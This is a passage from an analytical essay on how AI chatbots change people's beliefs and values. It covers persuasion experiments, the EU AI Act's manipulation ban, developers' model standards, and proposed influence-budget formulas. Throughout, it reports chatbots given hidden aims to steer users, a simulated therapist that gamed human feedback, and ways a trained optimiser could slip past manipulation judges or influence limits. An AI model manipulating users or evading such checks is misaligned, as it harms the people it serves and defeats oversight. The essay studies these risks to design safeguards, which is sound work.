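But the extra cues made no detectable difference to the outcome. In the policy studies, both versions of the chatbot changed people's views more than the cards did and made them more willing to sign a petition. Neither had a significant effect on donations compared with the cards.

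The results differed in the other domains. Both versions were more effective than the cards at changing how people invested, and telling the chatbot to manipulate made it better at strengthening views people already held. In the health studies, the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. One possible reason is that the health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found unusually convincing. The comparison therefore shows the chatbot's effect relative to one-sided written material, which varied in persuasiveness.

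Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A developer who tested a chatbot on American investors would learn little about its influence on Indian patients.

### Changed minds and changed values

The DeepMind studies measured changes in belief and behaviour, which can occur without a change in values. In the investment task, the researchers told participants to aim for the highest profit over five years, so someone who moved money into the riskier fund had probably changed their mind about which fund would earn more. They could have done this without starting to care more about money or less about security.

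The policy task is harder to interpret because the same move on the slider, such as from 60 to 30, could reflect a change of belief or a change of values. Someone might turn against a farm subsidy after hearing that corrupt officials steal the money, or after coming to care less about farmers.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) came close to asking about values in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study of everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States talk to GPT-4o about questions such as whether to spend more time earning money or improving their quality of life. In some conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim, such as promoting productivity over well-being. But they measured its influence on the question about work and quality of life by asking how far people agreed that overworking can improve life outcomes. Someone could come to agree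 with this and still value free time as much as before.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulative language could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most, and found no correlation between the manipulative strategies detected and the size of the change. This agrees with the DeepMind result, though the methods differed. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which a chatbot with only a hidden aim steered people towards harmful choices nearly as effectively as one that also used explicit psychological strategies.

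Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025) on real conflicts between people, in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to repair the relationship. Willingness to repair a relationship is close to a moral judgement, but measuring it doesn't show whether participants came to blame the other person more, which is partly a belief about what happened, or came to think that people owe each other fewer apologies.

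We also know little about how long these effects last. This matters because a view that someone holds for only ten minutes, while still thinking about a persuasive conversation, is hardly a value. The DeepMind researchers and Shen's team both measured beliefs in the same session as the conversation. Costello found lasting effects, but on beliefs rather than values.

An experiment on values would have to separate them from beliefs. After a conversation about work, for example, researchers could offer people a series of imaginary jobs with stated pay, hours and effects on health. Because everyone would have the same facts, differences in their choices would be better evidence of differences in their values. The researchers could repeat the exercise months later, with choices unrelated to work, to see whether any change had lasted and spread. A clear result would show that people's values had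 changed, but not whether the change was legitimate.

### Why the scores do not measure legitimacy

Thumbs-up ratings and persuasion scores don't show how a change happened, and neither does the recommender penalty. If Daniel and Elsa changed equally and were equally pleased, their ratings and scores would be the same.

Asking users for approval later would catch some bad cases, such as when people regret sending a message Claude wrote, but it would have the same weaknesses as any test that relies on the later self's judgment.

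A persuasion score also includes cases where people change their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the amount of factual information in a chatbot's replies increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring the replies to the individual did. A developer who trained a chatbot to get a low persuasion score might therefore make it less informative. Such a chatbot would also be unable to talk anyone out of a conspiracy theory.

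Counting manipulative cues comes closer to measuring legitimacy because it examines how the influence works. But the DeepMind list contains only eight cues, and the results suggest how an optimiser could get round it. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, yet people who encountered them were less likely to change their views or act as the chatbot urged. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have used such appeals more often with people who were already resisting. If the appeals do put people off, however, a chatbot trained purely to persuade would learn to drop them. Its cue count would fall as it became more persuasive, and a developer relying on that count would conclude that it had become safer.

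## Rules written in words: the EU AI Act and the developers' own standards

Checking a chatbot's replies against a list of eight cues leaves little room for discretion. Lawmakers and AI developers have mostly written broader rules that forbid manipulation in general terms. These can cover methods nobody had thought of when the rules were written, but a regulator, a court or another AI model has to decide case by case which influence is acceptable.

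### The elements of the EU ban

The EU AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The original proposal covered only "subliminal techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques.

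To apply the ban, a regulator has to find a forbidden technique, distorted behaviour, an impaired decision and significant harm, with a plausible causal link connecting them. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each element, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

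To fall under the Act's ban, a technique must be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example through images that flash by too quickly to see. The European Commission includes effects on how people form values and opinions in this influence. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities. According to the Commission's edition of *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

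The word "purposefully" doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to game human feedback during training, as the simulated therapist did. It exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. A similar exception covers chatbots that sometimes make up facts despite safeguards and warnings. Bad advice that training has reinforced doesn't look incidental in that sense, even if no developer wanted it.

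The technique must also have the aim, effect or likely effect of materially distorting behaviour. As in EU consumer law, regulators normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects. This test could miss a chatbot that gives 98% of its users sensible advice and manipulates the rest, so the Commission allows regulators to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

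The distortion must work by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The Commission mainly considers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It judges significance by factors such as severity, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether the harm lasts. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. The company would be liable even if it had only wanted to make people healthier, unless it had taken proper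 precautions.

### Persuasion, consent and a chatbot that cures smoking

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion. The European Commission accepts that persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but expects it to be open about the system's aims, rely on accurate information and leave people able to weigh it. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and neither are personalised recommendations if the algorithm is transparent and users can control it.

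Consent can make a subliminal technique lawful. The Commission gives the example of a system that uses such techniques to help people learn a language faster, which it does not consider manipulative if the system's methods are disclosed and users freely choose it. This resembles Mele's exception for people who arrange to have their own reasoning bypassed.

Another of the Commission's examples is harder to reconcile with any procedural account of legitimacy. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to live more healthily and stop smoking. The Commission places the chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The example does not mention consent, although the Commission requires explicit consent when doctors use subliminal techniques in treatment. Article 5(1)(a) therefore gives no protection to smokers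 who want to quit but object to subliminal methods, as long as the result is good for them.

This choice is defensible for a criminal-style prohibition. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites those fines as a reason to interpret the ban narrowly. Consumer protection, data protection and other laws may also apply to the chatbot. But a system can comply with Article 5(1)(a) and still change people's values in a way that Ammann would call illegitimate.

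### Value change without a distorted decision

The article concerns decisions, but a person's values can change even if no single decision is distorted. Suppose that Alice's assistant soothes her a little every evening for a year. By the end she cares less about her health, and she orders a burger knowing what it will do to her. She probably would not have ordered it if "otherwise" means a year without the assistant, but she probably would have if it means the same evening without that evening's reassurance. The article does not specify which comparison to make, so it has the same baseline problem as the recommender penalty but no formula for the baseline.

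A regulator would still have some room to act. *Recital 29* includes harms that build up over time, and the Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a possible impairment. Alice also does not know how the assistant has been affecting her. If her diet made her seriously ill, her case would begin to look like that of the well-being chatbot. A case would be much harder to bring if the assistant had gradually made her care less about loyalty or her religion and she had suffered no illness or loss, because the Commission's list of main harms does not include a change in someone's values.

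In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and two colleagues argued that lawmakers working on an earlier draft should draw on research into preference change instead of considering only subliminal messages. They also wanted harm to include the loss of people's time and of their right to an unmanipulated opinion. The final text covers more techniques than the draft but still requires significant harm, so it seems not to cover manipulation that changes a person's opinion without harming them in any other way.

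*Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) tries to make the article more usable and more protective. It defines the three kinds of technique, uses psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative examples, and proposes changes to the wording. The examples should help regulators recognise manipulation. They help less in Alice's case, because one evening's reassurance may be harmless by itself, and she changes only after many such evenings.

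The article also does little to prevent lock-in. An assistant that kept its users' values the same for decades would violate the article only if it also used a forbidden technique and caused significant harm.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. In a post in early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice and described enforcement as highly fragmented. Ireland alone has designated 15 supervisory authorities under the Act, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

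A single body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises the most widely used chatbots. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, its remit covers AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large platforms. The Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, asking leading developers about the safety, security and monitoring of their models, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These requests concerned the separate duties of companies that supply general-purpose models, so they do not show how the Office would handle a complaint about manipulation.

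Two newer bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. On the same day, the Commission used a different law to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

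An inspector can test for a breach of these bans by prompting a system and looking at the pictures. William Fry explains that a provider breaks them if it intends the system to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Manipulation is harder to reproduce, because an inspector can give a chatbot the same messages again but cannot observe how Alice would have changed if she had never installed it.

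### What the developers tell their models

Developers' own rules cover ordinary conversations whether or not anyone suffers significant harm. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Both companies revise these documents, so this comparison uses the January 2026 constitution and the December 2025 Model Spec.

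The constitution mainly addresses how Claude influences people. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and make well-reasoned arguments, and it may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's capacity to reason. Companies that build products on Claude cannot instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example by inventing a deadline.

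Anthropic also writes in Claude's constitution that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, "something has likely gone wrong". The test for people's reliance on Claude is instead whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

The Model Spec puts more weight on whose purpose the influence serves. An OpenAI model must not steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, or emphasising some views and leaving out others. Separate rules discourage flattery and anything that might isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the model. The Model Spec relies more on examples that show a good and a bad reply to the same message, and has no general test like Anthropic's disclosure test.

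The disclosure test has an advantage over approval ratings, because much manipulation stops working once its target knows about it. Elsa's cult would have had trouble recruiting her if it had described its methods on the first day. But while Alice would object to her assistant's soothing if she heard about it at the start, she might not after a year of it. The test would therefore be stronger if it required disclosure to the person whose values were at stake, before those values changed.

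It also requires only that the model would be comfortable disclosing its influence. A model could be trained to be comfortable with almost anything, and outsiders can't observe whether it is. If the assistant had to tell Alice what it was doing, she could object, and an auditor could compare the explanation with the conversation. But some good influence works less well when it is explained as it happens. A therapist may explain the method at the first session and then use it without further comment, roughly as in the Commission's example of the language learners.

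Reflective endorsement has the same weakness here as elsewhere, because Elsa would endorse her love of jazz. OpenAI's rule about agendas is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on what the user comes to think. But "agenda" suggests a purpose, and an assistant may soothe Alice only because training rewarded similar replies. The rule against flattery comes closer to covering her case.

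### The three jazz lovers under both kinds of rule

Suppose that AI systems had played the parts of Daniel's friend, Elsa's cult and Finley's recommender. The verdicts would probably be as follows.

| Case | Article 5(1)(a) | The developers' standards |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant suggests what Daniel might listen for | Lawful persuasion | Both allow it |
| A chatbot uses covert psychological pressure on Elsa, who ends up loving jazz and is otherwise unharmed | Outside the ban | Both forbid it |
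| The chatbot also gets Elsa to take drugs that damage her health | Prohibited | Both forbid it |
| A system shows Finley jazz videos until Finley is obsessed | Probably outside the ban | Depends on why it chose the videos |

The rules differ most clearly over Elsa. In her case, the chatbot breaches the EU ban only if the drugs cause significant harm, whatever methods it used. The developers' standards forbid the psychological pressure itself, so they come closer to legitimacy in the procedural sense. But they offer much weaker protection, because a company can rewrite its own standard and no regulator will fine it for falling short.

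Finley's case resembles the Commission's example of a music platform that infers users' moods and picks songs to match. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely there because people are just listening to music. It does treat addiction-like behaviour as a possible source of harm, so the answer could change if Finley stopped sleeping. The developers' standards do not bind a video platform's recommender. If a chatbot had suggested the videos, both would distinguish a suggestion made because Finley might enjoy jazz from one made to keep Finley watching, even though the transcript could be identical.

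### Standards for a social role

Rules like these need a justification, since users may not want what the rules require. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton offer one in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* starts from the claim that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values, often on the spot. The standard theory of rational choice describes how to pursue preferences consistently but does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. When someone's preferences have changed, or conflict between settings, it is also unclear what serving them would mean. The paper therefore proposes job-specific criteria for systems with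 a narrow job, and the ideal of a good assistant for general-purpose assistants. Because people disagree about such ideals, different systems could have different standards. The paper presents all this as a research agenda and does not claim to have a decisive argument for any part of it.

The proposal helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the eight formal objectives could not do, because the systems they dealt with had different roles. A personal trainer's job includes pushing reluctant people to exercise, as Diana presumably knew when she got one, but a video service's job does not include converting people to conspiracy theories. Similarly, a music teacher may try to make a pupil love jazz, while a bank's chatbot should stick to banking.

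A role can have bad standards even when the people most affected agree to them, as a cult's members would agree to their leader's. Their agreement helps justify the standards only if they could have refused and had not already been changed by the practice they were judging. The proposal therefore needs an independent account of acceptable influence, at least for the negotiation.

Standards also differ between cultures. Some parents expect a teacher to instil respect for tradition, and others expect the same teacher to encourage pupils to question it. AI systems with different standards might accommodate this if each community had its own system. The developer of a single chatbot with users in every country has to choose which standards it follows. The developer could limit it to what everyone accepts, which may be very little, or have it follow local expectations even where outsiders find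 them oppressive.

The role of a general-purpose assistant is also new and has hardly any settled standards. In one evening, the assistant may act as a tutor, a shop assistant and a confidant, and these roles permit very different kinds of influence. If the standards let a confidant say things about someone's marriage that a shop assistant should not, a system that scores higher by influencing the user has an incentive to get the user to confide in it.

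AI systems may change the standards as well. People used to soothing assistants may come to think that a good assistant should be soothing, and they will bring that opinion to the next negotiations over the standards. Human professions also shape what people expect of them, so this is a matter of degree, but few professions talk to hundreds of millions of people every week, as AI assistants do. Making the standards permanent now would avoid this drift, but it would also hold later generations to what people happened to think in the 2020s.

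### Whoever scores the standard decides what it means

Precise rules are easier to check than broad ones, but also easier to get round. A ban on images that last less than a tenth of a second permits images that last slightly longer. A broader ban on bypassing people's reason covers both, but a company may not know in advance what else it covers. With large fines at stake, cautious companies might drop some legitimate teaching or therapy. The newer EU bans combine the two approaches by naming the forbidden pictures fairly precisely and then requiring "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which leaves the details to judgement.

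When developers train a model to follow a broad standard, the standard becomes narrower. A person or another model has to rate how well each reply complies. Anthropic has said that Claude itself helps to rank possible replies by the constitution. Training optimises for these ratings, so in practice a reply meets the standard if the rater approves it.

This can still be better than training on users' approval. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes judging whether something meets a particular norm from saying which option one prefers overall. A judge asked whether a reply manipulates the user may mark down flattery that the user enjoyed.

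But an optimiser makes many attempts. Suppose that a judge passes 5% of manipulative replies by mistake, at random, and that a system tries 30 of them during training. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

A second judge would cut this from 79% to $1 - 0.9975^{30}$, or about 7%, if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, but wouldn't reduce it at all if both judges made the same mistakes. Two copies of one model may well share most of their mistakes, and so may two models trained on similar data. Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones in any case, because a form of manipulation that always looks like good advice will pass every time, and training will reinforce it. The simulated therapist's written reasoning, which nearly always appealed to the user's well-being, suggests what such a reply might look like.

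Like Article 5(1)(a), a judge that reads one reply at a time would also miss that Alice has come to care less about her health, because no single evening's reassurance shows it. Developers could have the judge read a year of conversations instead, but it would then have to decide whether she had grown or been worn down, and nothing in the written standard would settle that.

For these reasons, precise rules and broad standards seem to suit different purposes. Developers can write precise bans on conduct that shows up in a record, such as hidden images, invented deadlines or a cancel button that does not work. Broad standards are more useful to judges whose verdicts never enter training, because the system is then not trained to satisfy those judges. The expert testers who felt that OpenAI's April 2025 update was slightly off were judges of this kind. It is difficult to keep such judges independent,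 because a company that repeatedly discards the versions its testers dislike and releases the ones they pass is selecting for models that satisfy the testers, much as population-based training selected for recommenders that changed their users.

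## Asking people which changes in themselves they accept

Regulators and courts decide which kinds of influence the EU's ban allows, and under the developers' standards another AI model often decides. The people whose values are at stake could decide instead. One smoker might welcome hypnosis but object to subliminal messages, while another might feel the opposite. A system that asked could treat each smoker as they wished.

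### Preferences about how one changes

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that any ethics of preference change needs both meta-preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's higher-order desires, and preferences about how the change happens.

Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden influence because people unaware of it cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On his account, learning and deliberate character planning are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods of changing preferences that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their interests and help them towards their goals.

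This criterion gets the clear cases right, since Daniel chose how he would change and Elsa would presumably have refused the cult's methods beforehand. It also allows more growth than asking people to approve a new value in advance. Daniel could accept being changed by listening to jazz even though he could not have known what loving it would be like.

However, people may not prefer what they have reason to prefer. Some would like an assistant to trick them into exercising, and many have never considered the question. People's preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences, can also conflict with their ordinary preferences. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If a man loves football but mildly wishes he cared about it less, an assistant should not take that wish as permission to put him off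 the game. They also note that people often resolve such conflicts differently depending on their circumstances and how someone presents the issue.

### What repeated answers can show

If designers use people's answers to decide what a system may do, they need to know how stable those answers are and why they change. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports an experiment on this in which people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes.

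Participants took part in up to five sessions, up to three days apart, and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, rearranged so that people would be less likely to remember them. Seven of the eight features favoured the same patient in the two easiest of these pairs, while four features favoured each patient in the two hardest.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, their answers to a repeated pair differed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Tossing a coin for each answer would give a rate of 34% to 38%, rather than 50%, because chance alone makes one answer more common than the other over six to ten attempts. The rate for the least stable pair was more than half the rate expected from guessing.

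Carelessness does not seem to fully explain the variation in people's answers. Answers varied more when the case was difficult and when the participant considered more features. People who spent longer on their decisions were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

This instability made it harder to train a model to predict people's judgements. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how stable their answers were, and how similar the decision rules inferred from different sessions were. They trained small neural networks on each person's answers. These networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. A language model trained on everyone's answers had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more errors for every group. For the least stable people, networks trained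 on one session also tended to become less accurate over time.

The researchers could not tell from these data who had reconsidered and who was merely inconsistent. Some people came to rely on fewer features, for good or bad reasons. Others kept using many but weighted them differently in each session, perhaps because they had not yet formed a view or because they preferred to consider each case afresh.

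Collecting more choices would not necessarily help. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour without making some normative assumptions. Inconsistent choices could come from a careless person with fixed values or a careful person whose values are changing.

The researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, but their data suggest that these reasons need checking too. They asked people who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers gave the least accurate ratings, at least when judged against the decision rules inferred from their choices. They relied on only a few features but reported that more had mattered.

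The experiment lasted only about eight days and used hypothetical cases, so it provides little evidence about slow changes in values. It does show how much people's answers can vary when nobody is trying to influence them. If Alice accepted a kind of influence in March and rejected it in April, designers could not infer from those two answers that her assistant had changed her mind.

### Would the change make someone wiser?

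In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview people and collect their reasons. They then asked people whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser, and combined the answers into a "moral graph".

"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" defines a value by what people pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. If you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with a close friend, you might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a good conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it reflects something you care about for its own sake. One value is wiser than another in a given situation if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against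 something else.

The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about personal experiences or people they admired. It summarised the participant's value on a card, which they could edit.

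GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most people agreed, the researchers added an arrow between the two values. They ranked the values using PageRank, an algorithm devised for web pages, which lets support accumulate along a chain of arrows.

The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants judged that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity would become wiser, because curiosity was a better way to give a child the sense of achievement that discipline was meant to provide. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues would call a move from one to the other a "shift in focus", because the parent would now care about something different.

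About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the same trial, found that disagreement about which value was wiser eliminated only two of 71 possible arrows in the graph. The report cautions that nobody had yet used a model trained on the graph, and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had real consequences.

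The researchers designed the stories to make each move seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, which weakens this agreement as evidence. They acknowledge they do not know how far a convincing story could sway people. One test would be to write equally persuasive stories for both directions of the same move and show them to separate groups. If both groups approved, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than wisdom.

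The researchers wanted to decide which values a chatbot should follow, but one could ask the same question about changes in its users. People who had never used Alice's assistant could judge whether she had become wiser. Their opinions would not depend on how it had soothed her, which is an advantage over asking Alice after she has changed.

A story that described only a person's old and new values would leave out how the person came to change. Coming to love jazz may be a shift in focus for both Daniel and Elsa, in which case the graph would give no basis for judging the change. Much of what people call growth is coming to care about something new. If someone joined an unpopular religion, most judges might think the convert less wise simply because the judges did not share the faith.

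*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places this work in a broader programme based on "thick models of value". These models would record why people hold their values and how the values fit together. They would also restrict what counts as a value, excluding addictions and passing fads. One aim is to distinguish people who have reconsidered what matters, in a way they would endorse on reflection, from people whose values have drifted because of pressure or manipulation.

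Edelman and colleagues argue that adding meta-preferences to an ordinary ranking of preferences does not settle which conditions distort a choice. A thick model could at least make decisions about those conditions explicit, although people would still disagree about them. They describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

### Five limits on an optimiser

The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped that a very capable AI system might one day propose new arrows for people to check. The institute recognised that a series of moves could lead to a bizarre result even if each one looked sound. Kanwal and Tran address a similar danger by limiting how much an AI system may influence someone over time.

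In their framework, Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, using only policies that satisfy certain constraints. They propose five, which they call meta-preferences.

| Constraint | What it requires | What it might mean for Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between a person's cravings, goals, commitments and values | Don't encourage cravings that undermine her commitment to her health |
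| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when the person looks back | Act in ways she will still support at the end |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to a baseline, both at each step and in total | Don't change what she cares about too much or too quickly |
| Epistemic integrity | No increase in factual errors that affect preferences | Don't tell her that a bad blood test looks fine |
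| Empowerment under uncertainty | More effort to preserve options when the system is less sure what the person wants | Don't cancel her gym membership while she is undecided |

This model represents beliefs separately from preferences, unlike the one Carroll and colleagues used for Bob and Diana. Epistemic integrity would therefore rule out showing Bob conspiracy videos that mislead him, but allow a trainer to nudge Diana to exercise. Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, though, so Alice's assistant could still persuade her that a long life is overrated.

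Inner coherence could even favour the assistant's soothing. Kanwal and Tran measure incoherence as

$$J_{\text{coh}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at step $t$, $s_t$ is their situation and beliefs, and $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how strongly their different preferences conflict. The number $\gamma$ can give less weight to later conflict. The total must stay below a chosen limit. Alice's craving for burgers conflicts with her commitment to her health, and the assistant can end that conflict by weakening either one. Kanwal and Tran suggest bringing everyday goals into line with deeper commitments, but the formula gives the same credit if the commitment gives way.

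Reflective endorsement does not prevent this, because the formula relies on the later self's judgement. Empowerment might give her some protection, but Kanwal and Tran do not write it as a formal constraint, unlike the other four. The limit on influence would therefore have to provide much of the protection against a gradual change in her values.

### Spending an influence budget

For bounded influence, designers compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. The gap at step $t$ is

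$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right),$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. The policy must satisfy both

$$\Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B.$$

The number $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit at each step, and $B$ is the influence budget for the whole period.

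Suppose designers measure how much Alice cares about her health on a 100-point scale, with a limit of 10 points each week and 40 in total. Each week, the assistant moves her one point further below the baseline.

| Week | Gap from baseline | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 36 |
| 9 | 9 | 45 |

The gap never exceeds 10, so every week stays within the per-step limit, but the total exceeds 40 in week nine. The budget therefore catches a series of small shifts that would each be acceptable alone.

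Another problem with the formula is that it counts the same gap again every week it lasts. Suppose a tutor helps Daniel to like jazz five points more than he would have under the baseline, and the change lasts. That uses five points of the budget every week, so the total passes 40 in week nine even if the tutor has no further effect on him. To stay within the budget, the tutor would have to make him like jazz less again. Over a long enough period, the formula would rule out any lasting change, however small, which would be a form of lock-in.

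Kanwal and Tran say they want to limit how much a system shifts someone's preferences and how quickly. Designers could follow that description more closely by counting only the new movement each week. Suppose they allowed two points of movement a week and 40 in total. An assistant that moved Alice by one point every week would always stay within the weekly limit, but it would exceed the total in week 41. Daniel's tutor would use five points once, and Daniel could go on liking jazz.

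Comparing expected preferences has another weakness. Suppose a recommender has an equal chance of moving someone 20 points to the political left or 20 points to the right. The person's expected position doesn't change, so the recommender uses none of its budget. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would avoid this problem.

Like the recommender penalty, even a better formula would measure only the amount of influence, not how that influence worked. The limit could reduce the damage from manipulation that other checks miss, but it would also restrict good teaching.

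Kanwal and Tran leave open the thresholds, the measure of distance and the baseline. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works badly for someone who is already developing an addiction. They did not test their framework in a simulation or with real users. Measuring influence on one person would also be difficult, because people's answers to identical questions varied so much in the kidney experiment.

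They object that unambiguous desirability is too cautious, but whether their own proposal does better depends on the numbers designers choose. A budget of zero would allow no departure from the baseline, and a large enough budget would allow almost anything.

Kanwal and Tran also chose the five constraints themselves, and they say their choices are not the only correct ones. Designers could bring the framework closer to the original idea of meta-preferences by letting people set their own limits. For example, Daniel might give a music tutor a large budget for changing his preferences and a shopping app none.

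### When the system changes the answers

Giving people this control creates an incentive to influence how they use it. If the assistant can score higher with Alice's permission, it could spend months persuading her that a good assistant should stop people worrying, and then ask whether she would like to be soothed. Asking Alice which changes to her meta-preferences she accepts would not solve this, because the assistant could influence that answer too. Adding another level of questions would repeat the problem.

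Asking can also help create the preference it is meant to discover. Kanwal and Tran describe asking as an intervention, because people's answers depend on wording, question order, and whether they are choosing, rating or pricing the options. "Would you like to worry less about food?" and "Would you like to care less about your health?" might describe the same change, but Alice could easily answer them differently.

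The moral-graph trial shows how hard it is to ask people about their values without influencing them. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. It may have helped them recognise values they already had, or form new ones. In an interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a woman who had called abortion murder objected to a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs, because she wanted it to apply only to Christians. The chatbot assured her that her card would not guide conversations with all users, although the project aimed to train one model that would work for everyone.

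One way to limit the regress is to make permissions harder to change than ordinary choices, much as countries make their constitutions harder to change than ordinary laws. Alice could order a different dinner immediately, but a new permission to influence her values might take effect only if she confirmed it a month later, and the assistant could not raise the subject in the meantime. This would guard against passing moods and sudden pressure, but it would help less against influence that lasted a year. A longer delay would leave people bound by permissions they had good reason to change.

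Franklin and colleagues' warning about weak meta-preferences suggests another safeguard. If higher-level preferences do not automatically override lower-level ones, a manipulator cannot succeed just by changing what someone wants to want. Suppose Elsa's cult made her want to love jazz while she still hated listening to it. Her dislike would count against giving her more treatment, and someone might notice the conflict and realize that something was wrong. The cult would have to change both preferences, which is harder, although it might well succeed in her case.

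Designers could also remove the reward for changing Alice's permissions, using the approach Farquhar and colleagues proposed for delicate state. They would score the assistant using the permissions Alice would have given without it. Her tastes and values could still change in ways she had accepted, but the assistant would gain nothing by persuading her to accept more. This requires predicting only her views about influence, which is easier than predicting all her values. But the assistant might still change those views by accident, and it would get no credit for improving them, for example by teaching someone to distrust flattery.

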